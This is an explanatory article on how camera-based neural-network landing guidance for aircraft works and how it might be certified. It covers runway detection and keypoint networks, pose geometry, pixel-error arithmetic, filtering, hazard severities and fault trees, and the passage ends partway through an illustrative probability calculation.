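# Assurance of neural-network landing guidance in aircraft: verification, explainability and pilot oversight

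## How aircraft land automatically, and why neural networks are being added

Neural-network landing guidance uses an onboard camera to work out where an aircraft is relative to a runway. A neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, locates the runway in each image. Other software uses that location to calculate the aircraft's position and its deviation from the intended approach path. A pilot can read these on a display, or an autopilot can use them to steer. Developers have flown such systems on aircraft as small as a Cessna 182 and as large as an Airbus A350, but no aviation authority appears to have certified one. Much of the difficulty lies in assurance, the planned activities and evidence that justify confidence that a function is safe enough for its use.

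Airliners have landed automatically for decades by following radio beams, and some light aircraft have been able to do so since 2020 by following satellite signals.

### The final approach

An aircraft on final approach stays lined up with the runway centreline and descends at a steady angle, usually about three degrees. Pilots call this descent path the glide slope, or glidepath. At three degrees, the aircraft descends roughly 300 feet for every nautical mile it covers. Just above the runway, the pilot or autopilot raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare, and the wheels touch down.

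Most landings need no electronic help, as the textbook chapter *Landing Systems* notes. The pilot judges the approach by looking at the runway. This works in visual meteorological conditions, the legal term for weather with enough visibility and distance from cloud to fly by looking out. In cloud or fog the crew needs instruments, and the simpler radio aids give only sideways guidance. On the "non-precision" approaches that Silicon Chip's *Instrument Landing Systems* (2004) describes, the pilot lines up with the runway by radio but reads height from an altimeter that measures air pressure.

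The instrument landing system (ILS) provides lateral and vertical guidance from two transmitters at the runway. The localiser, beyond the far end of the runway, sends out two overlapping beams, angled slightly to either side of the centreline and each carrying its own tone. A receiver in the aircraft compares the strength of the tones. Equal strength means that the aircraft is on the centreline, and any difference moves a needle left or right. A transmitter beside the touchdown area provides vertical guidance along the glide slope in the same way. The system gives the crew two angles rather than the aircraft's position, so the same needle deflection means a larger error in feet far from the runway than close to it.

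Satellite guidance produces a similar display using a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS. A receiver on the aircraft calculates its position from the timing of the satellites' signals, and the avionics compare that position with an approach path stored in a database. The runway needs no transmitter of its own, although the more precise versions add corrections from a ground station or additional satellites.

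An instrument approach of this kind has a decision height, by which the pilot must have the runway or its lights in view. If neither is in view, the pilot goes around, adding power and climbing away to try again or divert. On a basic ILS approach, the decision height is typically 200 feet above the runway. At that height, a light turboprop descending at three degrees and 110 knots is about twenty seconds from touchdown. The most demanding approaches, called Category III, have a much lower decision height or none, and the crew normally leaves the landing to the autopilot.

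### Automatic landing in service

In a conventional automatic landing, the autopilot steers to keep both ILS deviations at zero. A radar altimeter, which times a radio echo from the ground, triggers the flare, and the localiser keeps the aircraft on the centreline while it brakes. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, automatic landing also requires a certified aircraft, suitable airport infrastructure, an authorised procedure and pilots trained to follow it. Few runways meet these conditions. *Unusual Attitude*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), put the number in 2020 at a few hundred busy runways in the United States, compared with thousands that have a GPS approach.

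Garmin, an avionics manufacturer, built its emergency Autoland to use those thousands of GPS runways. An occupant presses a guarded button, or the system activates itself when the pilot stops responding, and the aircraft selects an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down its engine. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified it in 2020, on the Piper M600. By June 2026 more than 2,000 aeroplanes carried it, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), and it had made its first landing in a real emergency in December 2025. In September 2026 Pilatus announced that the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had certified the function on its PC-12 PRO turboprop, as AVweb's *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* reported. The approval covers emergencies only. *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021),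 EASA's introduction for pilots and controllers, warns against using the system when the pilot is fully capable of landing.

Garmin's engineers described how the system works to Twin & Turbine, a magazine for owner-pilots, in 2019. The software chooses an airport by weighting criteria such as fuel, runway length, terrain and weather and ranking the candidates, which takes 0.8 seconds or less. The aircraft manufacturer sets the weights. For the M600, Piper specified an ideal minimum runway of 5,000 feet, with 4,500 acceptable if there was no other choice. Once the aircraft passes the final approach fix, where the final descent begins, the system is committed to that runway. It follows the GPS glidepath like an ordinary autopilot and blends in radar altimeter readings very close to the ground. Garmin had first tried to land using GPS alone, but the results varied with signal quality. Phil Straub,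 who ran Garmin's aviation business, explained to Avionics News (2021) that GPS height is too inaccurate for the flare and that runways are not all flat.

The evidence strongly suggests that Garmin's system uses neither a camera nor a trained network, although neither Garmin nor the regulators seem to have said so explicitly. Garmin's engineers rehearsed the flare by "landing" hundreds of times on virtual runways that they had entered in the airport database at 5,000 feet above the Kansas plains, where a camera would have had nothing to look at. When the *Twin & Turbine* writer flew a demonstration, the aircraft touched down slightly left of the painted centreline and exactly on the centreline in the database. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* states that the system selects only airports with a published satellite-based or area-navigation approach, that it has no information about people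 or equipment on the runway, and that if it loses GPS, the aircraft flies straight on without attempting to land until the signal returns. A vision function would have given the system a fallback when it lost GPS.

Loose use of the term "AI" can obscure this distinction. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, classed Autoland as an "AI system" in *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025). For assurance purposes, Autoland is conventional software because engineers wrote its rules and can identify them. Its certification therefore sets no precedent for a trained network.

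### Reasons for adding a camera

Developers most often justify adding neural networks by pointing to airports without ground equipment. Airbus (2026) wants to bring automatic landing to airports that lack advanced ground infrastructure, and small airports often have no ILS because of its cost. On its own, this is a modest reason, at least in the United States, where many runways already have a GPS approach that Garmin's system can fly.

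A bigger problem is that satellite signals are faint by the time they reach an aircraft, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them and make the receiver compute a false position (spoofing). Planned and unplanned outages also occur. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) makes these risks central to its case. The report came out of a joint project between the FAA and Daedalean, a Zurich company that was developing a camera-based landing system. One aim was to find out whether such a system could serve as a backup when GPS fails or cannot be trusted.

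An independent source of position is useful even when the existing one seems to work, because the existing one may be spoofed. A jammed receiver usually reports that it has lost the signal, but a spoofed one may keep reporting a plausible position, and the crew can discover the error only by comparing it with a source that fails for different reasons. A camera is one such source because it measures the runway directly, without using satellites or ILS transmitters. If two sources disagree, the crew can tell that one is wrong but not which. A third source allows the faulty one to be outvoted, as long as the other two do not share the fault.

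Balduzzi and colleagues also argue from accidents in light aircraft. They cite EASA figures showing that 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing, with about 20% involving human error, and that perception is the highest human risk factor. Because more than 90% of accidents happen in visual conditions, they conclude that a system which reduced human error on landing in good weather could improve safety significantly. The figures support this conclusion less well than they appear to. Light aircraft do most of their flying in good weather, so most of their accidents would happen in good weather anyway. The 41% also combines badly judged approaches, where guidance would help, with gusts, bounced touchdowns and losses of control on the runway, where knowing the aircraft's position mostly would not help.

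An ordinary camera also cannot see through cloud, a problem ILS was invented to overcome. Daedalean restricted its system to hard-surface runways in daytime visual conditions, in which a healthy and attentive pilot can see the runway too. In those conditions the camera can help a pilot who misjudges the approach, or guide an autopilot when the satellites are unavailable, but it cannot replace Category III equipment in fog. Some researchers have tried to extend the usable conditions with other sensors. The Technical University of Munich's C2Land, which landed a four-seat Diamond DA42 in Austria without pilot assistance, processed infrared as well as visible light, according to Air & Space's *Automated Landings—Even at Small Airports—Are About to Get Easier*. It also compared its images with the GPS position, and so lost some of the independence that makes a camera attractive.

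### What a neural network is

People can easily find a runway in a photograph, but it is very hard to write rules that let a computer do the same. Runways differ in width, colour and markings, and light and weather change how each one looks. A rule such as "look for a grey four-sided shape with white stripes" could miss a wet runway that reflects the sky, or mistake a grey road beside it for the runway. Developers therefore train neural networks to recognise runways instead of writing the rules by hand.

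A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers, in this case the brightness and colour of each pixel. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs x₁ … xₙ by numbers called weights, adds them up with a constant b, and applies a simple function, often one that replaces any negative result with zero:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Each layer of units passes its outputs to the next, and the last layer gives the answer, such as the positions of the runway corners in the image. Networks that process images commonly have millions of weights.

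At the start of training the weights are more or less random, and so are the answers. The developers supply many images for which they already know the right answer, often because a person has marked the runway by hand. For each batch of images a program computes the loss L, a single number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the program moves each weight a little that way:

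w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After many repetitions, the errors on the training images become small. The developers then test the network on images they kept out of training, because a network that does well on its training images can still do badly on new ones.

Running a trained network on new inputs is called inference, and in an aircraft the network's weights stay fixed during inference. Bas Gouverneur, then chief executive of Daedalean, told Scerri in an interview that the company trains the algorithm on one dataset, verifies it on a separate one, "locks" it and loads it into the avionics, so that nothing changes in flight. He called the result deterministic, which is an advantage for testing because the same image always yields the same answer. However, this does not make the answer to an untried image predictable, and two images that look alike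 to a person can differ in thousands of pixels.

Nobody can predict that answer by reading the code, either. An engineer who wants to know why Autoland passed over a short runway can find the 4,500-foot limit and trace it to Piper's requirement. A neural network's code contains only instructions to multiply, add and repeat, and much the same code could find tumours in X-rays. The network's ability to find runways comes from the values of its weights. Each weight contributes a little to many answers, so no single weight stands for "runway edge" or "wet surface", and retraining can change them all at once. Aviation's usual way of gaining confidence in software relies heavily on tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, but the individual weights of a trained network cannot be traced in this way.

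### Who has built what

Airbus has the longest public record of this work on large aircraft. It launched ATTOL (Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing) in June 2018, and in 2020 an A350-1000 landed automatically using image recognition. ASDNews' *Airbus Concludes ATTOL With Fully Autonomous Flight Tests* (2020) reports that about 450 of more than 500 test flights gathered video for the algorithms, while six flights tested the automatic functions, each with five take-offs and landings. The resulting 30 landings are enough to show that the idea works, but far too few to measure how often it fails.

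DragonFly followed in November 2020, with automated emergency operations and pilot assistance among its aims. In 2023 Airbus started Optimate, which put an A350 cockpit on a road vehicle and is due to end with an automated gate-to-gate mission on an A350 test aircraft. The latest system to come from this work is the Vision Landing Application, which Airbus planned to demonstrate at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026. Airbus describes it as an additional, independent source of position that is in the research phase and "far from commercial certification". Matthieu Gallas, who leads autonomy work at Airbus, told Wormald much the same in *Airbus's edge-AI vision could help pilots land jets without ground assistance*. He also listed satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, among the components in use, so guidance from the camera alone is still a goal.

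Daedalean's Visual Landing System used a single forward-looking camera as its only external sensor. The company flew it in Florida in March 2021 with FAA researchers present. The resulting report remains the most detailed public account of such a system, but Daedalean's own employees wrote it, and the FAA states that it is not agency policy. Daedalean then sought certification first for a different product, a camera-based detector of other aircraft. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that approval was expected by early 2025, but in July 2025 the timeline on Daedalean's website still showed a first certified application as a future step.

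Destinus, a European drone developer, agreed in August 2025 to buy Daedalean for about $225 million and had completed the purchase by early January 2026, according to Aerospace Testing International. Destinus says Daedalean will keep developing civil systems, including pilot assistance and navigation, alongside military uses such as guidance for interceptors and cruise missiles. Gouverneur became the group's chief military programme officer. Landing guidance could fall under "pilot assistance", but the announced plans do not name it, and it is unclear whether the Visual Landing System will continue as a product.

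As of early October 2026, no learned landing function appears to have been certified anywhere. This conclusion relies on developers' statements and the absence of any announcement, which are weaker evidence than a regulator's list would be. EASA's first approvals of machine learning in the cockpit may well be for other functions. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* named runway-overrun warnings, and then traffic detection, as the likely candidates. Both the FAA and EASA are still writing the guidance that an applicant with a trained network would have to follow.

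## From camera image to landing guidance

A chain of programs turns a camera frame into landing guidance, and only some of them are trained networks. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents an open collection of runway images for developing such systems and describes a three-stage architecture that it credits to Daedalean. In the first stage, a network draws a box around the runway. Software then crops the image around that box, and a second network locates keypoints in the crop, usually the four corners of the runway. The third stage uses ordinary geometry to calculate the pose, which is the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway. The pose consists of six numbers, three for position and three for orientation (pitch, roll and heading).

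Daedalean's Visual Landing System, as Balduzzi and colleagues describe it, adds a tracker after the first stage and a filter after the third, so that its guidance is based on more than one camera frame.

| Step | Input | Output | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Full camera image | Box around each runway, with a confidence score | Yes |
| Tracking | Boxes from successive images | One continuous track for each runway | No |
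| Cropping | Full image and the selected box | Small image centred on the runway | No |
| Keypoint location | Small image | Positions of the corners, or other measurements of the runway's outline | Yes |
| Pose computation | Those measurements and the runway's real dimensions | Pose | No |
| Filtering | Poses from successive images | Smoothed pose | No |
| Output | Smoothed pose and the chosen glide slope | Lateral and vertical deviation | No |

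### Finding the runway

Daedalean's camera took six frames a second, each 4,096 by 3,000 pixels. The detection network processed the whole frame and returned a box and a confidence score for anything it classified as a runway. Such a network can miss a real runway or put a box around something else. On one of the 2021 test flights, the system briefly tracked a river whose two bridges looked like the ends of a runway.

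The tracker is conventional software that compensates for brief detection errors. It predicts where each box should appear in the next frame, allowing for the camera's movement, and attaches a new detection to an existing track if the two are close enough. It makes a track available for selection only after a set number of detections and drops it after a set number of frames without a detection.

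Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the effect of the second setting. If the network misses the runway in 10% of frames, a tracker set to stop after five missed frames has about a 1.6% chance of losing the runway within five minutes. Raising the limit to ten frames cuts the chance to about one in six million.

The calculation is optimistic because it treats every frame as an independent trial. Successive frames are nearly identical, so glare that hides the runway in one will probably hide it in the next nine. Waiting longer also means steering by extrapolation for longer. The computer on the test aircraft could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds, and the system lost the runway for a few seconds when the pilot turned hard. No setting would have helped much with the river, because it kept looking like a runway in successive frames.

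After the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the software enlarges the box around it to three times its size, cuts out that part of the image and rescales it to 128 by 128 pixels. The second network can then be small and fast, and it receives runways at a similar apparent size whatever their distance. However, the later stages all depend on the box, so if it surrounds the wrong object, they will measure the wrong object. Shrinking the image of a nearby runway also discards detail.

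### Locating the keypoints

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find the four corners of a runway in crops of 224 by 224 pixels. Image networks reduce a picture to a much coarser grid. A standard ResNet-18, one of the three networks they tried, turns a 224-pixel crop into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 pixels, so choosing the highest-scoring cell would give only a rough position. Many designs instead feed the whole grid into a "fully connected" layer that outputs coordinates, but this discards the grid's spatial layout and can add many weights.

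The team used an operator called soft-argmax. For each corner the network produces a heat map h, a grid in which a higher value marks a likelier location. A softmax turns the values into positive weights that add up to one:

P[i,j] = exp(h[i,j]) / Σ exp(h[i′,j′])

where the sum runs over every cell of the grid. The corner's position is the weighted mean of the grid coordinates:

x = Σ P[i,j] · j / (W − 1)

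y = Σ P[i,j] · i / (H − 1)

Here i and j are the row and column, counted from zero, and H and W are the numbers of rows and columns. Both results run from 0 to 1 across the crop.

Averaging makes sub-pixel positions possible. If 60% of the weight falls in column 3 of the 7-column grid and 40% in column 4, then x = (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4) / 6 ≈ 0.567, which is about 127 pixels across the crop. The highest-scoring column alone would give 112. Shifting one percentage point of weight from a column to its neighbour moves the position by about 0.4 pixels, so it can fall anywhere between the cells. Averaging also suits training because a slight change in the network's parameters shifts the position slightly, whereas a rule that picks the highest-scoring cell gives the same position until another cell scores higher.

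A finely graded estimate can still be wrong, so the measured errors matter more. With soft-argmax, the three networks had mean errors of 0.50 to 0.80 pixels. With fully connected layers, the same networks had mean errors of 1.46 to 10.59 pixels. These results probably understate the errors of the full chain somewhat. Every crop contained the whole runway, so the results don't include detection errors. The team also shrank images in which the runway was too large for the crop, so an error of half a pixel in a shrunken image could be one or two pixels in the original. Finally, they split the training and validation images at random, which probably put views of the same runways in both sets.

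Averaging can also fail. If a heat map has two peaks, one at the true corner and one at some other marking, the mean falls between them, where there may be nothing. Valentin and colleagues report that misplacing the far end of the runway is a common failure. In their example, the network put it 184 m too close.

Daedalean decided against relying on corners alone because trees can hide them, and the near corners leave the picture once the aircraft passes the threshold, the near end of the runway. Small corner errors also distort the height estimate, which depends on the angle between the runway's two sides in the image. The company's second network therefore outputs six measurements of the runway's outline. Two give the position of the vanishing point, where the sides would meet if they continued into the distance. Three are angles describing the outline's slant and spread, and the last is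 the distance in pixels to the threshold. Daedalean ran four copies of this network, trained from different random starting weights, and averaged their outputs. The disagreement among them also contributes to an uncertainty estimate.

### From keypoints to position

A single image cannot show scale. A runway 45 m wide seen from 6 km looks the same as a runway half as wide seen from 3 km. Calculating the distance therefore requires at least one real dimension, and Daedalean's software took the runway's width from an onboard database. A fixed formula then converted the width and the six measurements into a pose.

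With corners the usual method is a search for the pose that fits best. Valentin and colleagues write it as a weighted least-squares problem:

minimise over p and R: Σ ‖ (yₖ − project(ξₖ; p, R)) / σₖ ‖²

For each corner k, yₖ is the image position the network predicted, and ξₖ is the corner's surveyed location. The function "project" is the standard camera formula, which gives the pixel where that corner would appear to a camera at position p with orientation R. The reprojection error is the difference between that pixel and yₖ. Dividing the error by σₖ, the network's estimate of its uncertainty for that corner, gives less weight to corners the network is less sure of. The solver starts from a guessed pose, calculates where the corners would appear, adjusts the pose to reduce the errors, and repeats until they stop shrinking.

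Four corners give eight coordinates, but a pose has only six parameters, so usually no pose fits all the corners exactly. The solver returns the best overall fit, even when one corner is badly wrong. A far end misplaced by 184 m would distort the whole pose unless another check detected the poor fit. The calculation also becomes more sensitive to small errors as the aircraft gets lower. Valentin and colleagues say that standard solvers work in practice at approach angles of at least one degree.

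If the runway width stored in the database is 5% too small, the calculated distance and height are also 5% too small. Their ratio stays the same, so the angle down to the runway does too. Daedalean saw this at Vero Beach in Florida, where the stored width was slightly off. The system underestimated both distance and altitude, but the glide slope angle stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS reference.

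### What one pixel is worth

The images in LARD 2.0 are 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, and they cover approaches from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold. This is enough to work out how errors in pixels become errors in metres. The focal length in pixels is

f = 512 / tan 30° ≈ 887

and a runway of width W at distance Z spans

w = f · W / Z

pixels. A runway 45 m wide therefore spans about 6.7 pixels at 6,000 m. If the network measures it one pixel too wide, the calculated distance is about 5,200 m, which is 800 m short. One pixel too narrow gives about 7,100 m, an error of 1,100 m the other way. At 280 m the same runway spans about 143 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the distance by only 2 m. The error grows with the square of the distance:

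ΔZ ≈ Z² / (f · W) · Δw

Bougacha and colleagues chose their image size so that runways would still be recognisable at 6,000 m. That is sufficient for detection, the only stage they study, but the runway spans only seven pixels at that range, so an error of even half a pixel would change the estimated distance by about 450 m. Daedalean used a larger image and planned to start guidance only at 2 nautical miles (3.7 km).

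Directions are much easier to measure than distances. Near the centre of the image, one pixel corresponds to 1/887 of a radian, or about 0.065 degrees, at any range. If the network places the whole runway one pixel too far left, the sideways error is about 7 m at a range of 6,000 m and 0.3 m at 280 m. Airbus' *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, written during the ATTOL project, gives the full glide slope range as plus or minus 0.7 degrees, so one pixel is just under a tenth of the way from the centre of the scale to its end. A pilot or autopilot following the approach path mostly needs the angles, so a poor distance estimate is tolerable far from the runway.

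The 0.065-degree figure assumes, however, that the software has the camera's exact orientation. If the nose rises by one degree, the runway moves about 15 pixels down the image, so the software can't distinguish an error in the assumed pitch from an error in the aircraft's position. The orientation can come from inertial sensors, which measure rotation and acceleration, or from the image itself, because the runway's vanishing point shows where the horizon lies and which way the runway runs.

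The vanishing point, where the sides of the runway appear to meet, is hard to locate at long range. From 6,000 m on a three-degree approach, a runway 3,000 m long is only about 16 pixels tall in the LARD 2.0 images, and its width narrows from 6.7 pixels at the near end to 4.4 at the far end. A one-pixel error in the far width moves the vanishing point by roughly 15 to 40 pixels, or 1 to 2.6 degrees, which is more than the distance from the centre to the end of the glide slope scale. Using the runway's known length as a further constraint reduces the error, but inertial measurements of pitch and roll do not get worse with distance from the runway.

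### Filtering and output

Daedalean nevertheless left inertial data and the pilot's control inputs out of its filter so that the filtered pose would depend only on images. As a result, the filter had more noise to remove.

The filter is an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool in navigation. At each frame it predicts the new pose from a simple model of a descending aircraft and combines the prediction with the pose from the latest image, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on two simulated approaches, one straight and one curved. The unfiltered poses were noisy, especially on the curved approach, where a moving average left some large outliers. The Kalman filter removed most of the noise and left no large outliers on either approach.

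The simulation drew an independent random error for every frame, but the real network's errors were correlated from one frame to the next. On the training approaches, Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors took about 2.7 to 3.5 seconds, or 16 to 21 frames, to become uncorrelated. At 110 knots, an aircraft takes about 56 seconds to fly from 2 nautical miles to 0.3. The camera takes about 330 frames in that time, but they provide only as much information as about 18 independent measurements. The filter therefore removes less error than the simulation suggests. It also underestimates the remaining uncertainty, because it treats the errors as independent. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a complete analysis would have to account for the correlation, for example by using a filter designed for correlated errors.

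The last step converts the filtered pose into the two deviations that pilots know from ILS. For an aircraft a distance d before the threshold and a distance y to the side of the centreline, the lateral deviation is

δ = arctan( y / (d + 2,000 m) )

The formula measures the angle from a point on the centreline 2 km beyond the threshold, and the system measures vertical deviation from a point 1 km beyond it. If these points were at the threshold, the same error in metres would produce an ever larger deflection as the aircraft came close. The system also outputs the aircraft's position, an uncertainty and a validity flag for each quantity, and its own health status. In the documented design, guidance stops 0.3 nautical miles before the threshold, and the pilot or another system has to complete the landing.

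### Several stages or one network

Splitting the chain confines the trained networks to two narrow tasks. Engineers wrote the rules for everything else, so aviation's existing methods for software can cover it. Engineers can even test the geometry without photographs, by choosing a pose, calculating the measurements that a perfect network would return, and checking that the software recovers the same pose. Balduzzi and colleagues ran their filter simulations this way, adding errors to the perfect measurements, and note that simulating more approaches would take almost no extra effort.

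The learned parts also become easier to check, because a person can mark a runway's corners by hand and compare them with the network's output. During the test flights, the system drew its estimated runway outline over the camera image. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that if this outline looks right and the database is correct, the pose is guaranteed to be right, but this claim is too strong at long distances. In the LARD 2.0 example, an observer would struggle to notice an outline one pixel too wide, yet that error would shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

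In other designs, the network does more of the work. Airbus's network for ATTOL drew boxes around runways and also output the distance, localiser deviation and glide slope deviation, without a separate geometry stage. Airbus argued that sharing the early layers among several tasks would help the network to generalise. Trained on simulated images, it usually estimated distance to within a few percent, but its deviation estimates needed more work, and Airbus considered even 0.1 degrees a large error. Going by the pixel arithmetic, angles should be easier to estimate than distances. The network probably had trouble with them because it had to work out the camera's orientation from each image alone. Airbus expected better results from supplying known facts such as runway dimensions, which a modular system already gets from its database.

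*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) also uses a network to estimate position directly from an image. Its hypothetical system, devised for an FAA research project, keeps an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown. The network estimates lateral distance and heading, and a conventional flight management system and autopilot steer the aircraft. In a US patent, *Vision based autonomous landing using flight path vector* (2020), a second network determines the flight control inputs. The first network identifies parts of the runway and possible obstacles, and the second uses the aircraft's direction of flight and desired path, so this design, like the others, does not map images directly to control commands.

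A network that turned camera images directly into control commands could use the horizon, the approach lights and anything else that cropping removes, and its training could penalise errors according to their effect on the landing. But it would be much harder to assure. A runway corner has one correct position, whereas several control movements may be safe at the same moment, depending on the wind, the speed and what happens next. Recorded approaches would be a poor test, because the next recorded frame stays the same whatever command the network gives. And if the aircraft drifted left, engineers could not easily tell whether the network had misplaced the runway or had located it correctly and steered badly.

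The modular design does not completely isolate the learned parts. Engineers can verify that the filter's code does exactly what its design specifies, but the design assumes that the network's errors average zero and are independent from frame to frame. Daedalean's measurements show that the errors are not independent. On at least one runway they also did not average zero, and the bias was large enough for the company to leave that runway out of the performance calculation. Engineers therefore have to establish by statistical testing what kind of errors the network makes before they can use conventional methods to show that the filter's output is accurate.

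## Failure conditions and safety targets

How often the network may be wrong, and by how much, depends on how its errors would affect the aircraft. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the system's functions, identify how each could fail, and describe the effect on the aircraft, crew and passengers. Paul and colleagues, for example, considered both the loss and the undetected malfunction of each function in every phase of flight. Each entry is a failure condition, and its severity determines how often it may occur and how rigorously the developers have to work.

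### Severity, probability and assurance level

Aviation has four grades of severity above "no safety effect". The limits in the table are average probabilities per flight hour.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit, transport aircraft | Limit, lightest aeroplanes | Usual assurance level, transport aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, slightly smaller safety margins | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | D |
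| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, possibly a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | A |

A limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour allows one occurrence in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly that many hours. The limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, so the total risk to an aircraft is higher.

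The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E*, guidance for small aeroplanes that the standards body ASTM still cites, derives its safety targets from accident records. Single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds had about one fatal accident in restricted visibility per 10,000 flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. The FAA assumed that an aeroplane has about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁶ per hour for each. The airliner figure comes from the same calculation, using one serious accident per million hours and a hundred failure conditions.

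The limit on how often a system may cause a catastrophe is looser for light aircraft because they have crashed more often. It tightens for heavier small aeroplanes and reaches 10⁻⁹ for commuter aircraft. The limit for a landing system in a Cessna 182 is a thousand times higher than for one in an A350.

Failure probabilities suit parts that wear out or break at random. A programming mistake is there from the start and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, so engineers usually have no failure rate for software to put into the calculation. They rely instead on the design assurance level, which sets how much planning, review and testing the developers must do. A neural network doesn't fully fit either approach, because its errors are as repeatable as those of other software, but developers can also measure how often they occur on a set of images.

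### Advice to a pilot and full autonomy

Balduzzi and colleagues assessed Daedalean's Visual Landing System for two uses. In the first, the system advises a pilot, who lands in daytime visual conditions. In the second, the aircraft lands itself, and a "higher level system" takes the pilot's place in dealing with failures. The team included the second only as an example, outside the scope of its project. For the guidance and monitoring functions, Balduzzi and colleagues assigned these severities:

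| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, indicated | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, not indicated | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, indicated | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance wrong, not indicated | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring raises false alarms | Minor | Minor |

Even without a warning, a pilot can see that the guidance has been lost and land visually. An autonomous aircraft that loses guidance without a warning falls back to holding its attitude and altitude, and the higher level system has to detect the failure from that behaviour. Wrong guidance is worse than lost guidance because the autopilot keeps following it, which could lead to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft flies into the ground.

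The main benefit of a monitor is that wrong guidance, once indicated, is no more serious than lost guidance, since in both cases the aircraft stops using it and lands another way or goes around. The team's definition of incorrect guidance also includes errors that the system's stated uncertainty doesn't account for, so a system can fail by being overconfident.

The minor ratings for autonomy all assume that an alternative landing method exists, but an aircraft relying on the camera because it has lost GPS might have no other guidance for an automatic landing. Losing the camera's guidance could then be much worse than minor, even with a clear warning.

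The ratings for advice rely on the pilot. For unindicated wrong guidance, the hazard table says the guidance "seems correct to the crew" but assumes that the crew will notice its erratic behaviour by looking outside. Wrong guidance is not always erratic, however, and at Vero Beach the incorrect runway width made distances and altitudes consistently too small. The team also justified the major rating by citing a large reduction in safety margins, the same reason it gave for rating unindicated loss under autonomy as hazardous.

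From these severities, Balduzzi and colleagues assigned assurance levels to the functions. Guidance and monitoring needed level C if the system advised the crew and level A if the aircraft was autonomous. Runway detection needed only level D in both cases. They chose level D for the advisory system, reasoning that the crew would see a small picture of whatever it detected and reject anything that wasn't the runway. An autonomous aircraft has no crew to do this, and the table for autonomy lists only a total loss of detection, not false detections. The system checks detections against a runway database, which limits false ones to objects near a real runway, but the river it tracked in Florida shows they can still happen. Level D therefore looks too low for detection in an autonomous aircraft.

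The levels might be lower on a light aeroplane, because the FAA varies them with the class of aeroplane as well as with severity.

Paul and colleagues rated both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic in their runway alignment system, and assumed level A, whether or not a person could override the autopilot. They chose level A partly to give their method a demanding test, so their choice is not evidence that a real system would need it. Still, the contrast with Balduzzi and colleagues is reasonable, because a pilot two miles from the runway has time to look outside and correct the approach or go around, while there is very little time to act once an aircraft is drifting towards the runway edge after touchdown.

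### Tracing wrong guidance to its causes

A fault tree traces a failure condition back to the events that could cause it. If any one of several events is enough, engineers add their probabilities, which is a good approximation when the probabilities are small. If several events must happen together, engineers multiply the probabilities, provided that the events are independent.

Balduzzi and colleagues drew fault trees for two failure conditions that had occurred on their test flights. The first was unindicated loss of guidance, with causes such as a failed light sensor or a run of images in which the network failed to detect the runway. The second was unindicated wrong guidance, which by definition requires both that the guidance is wrong and that the function that should indicate the error has failed.

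One branch of the second tree covers the causes of wrong guidance. The system may be extrapolating the aircraft's pose because the detector has no current track of the runway, or it may have locked onto the wrong runway or onto something that isn't a runway. Two other causes don't involve machine learning. The crew may have selected the wrong runway, or the database may contain the wrong dimensions, as happened on the second test flight. The other branch covers the failure to indicate the error. The team had not yet built the monitor for this, so any wrong guidance during the tests was unindicated.

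The listed causes leave out measurement errors that the second network makes after the system has found the correct runway. A full analysis would need to include them, because in this design an error of about a pixel can shift the estimated position considerably.

The pilot doesn't appear in the tree either. Balduzzi and colleagues had already taken credit for the pilot when they rated the failure as major. An illustrative calculation, using invented failure rates and the limits for transport aircraft, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that every flight lasts one hour and ends in one landing, so that a limit per flight hour is also a limit per landing. Let p be the probability that the guidance is dangerously wrong on an approach, and m the probability that the monitor misses the error. If the two are independent, the requirement is

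p × m ≤ limit

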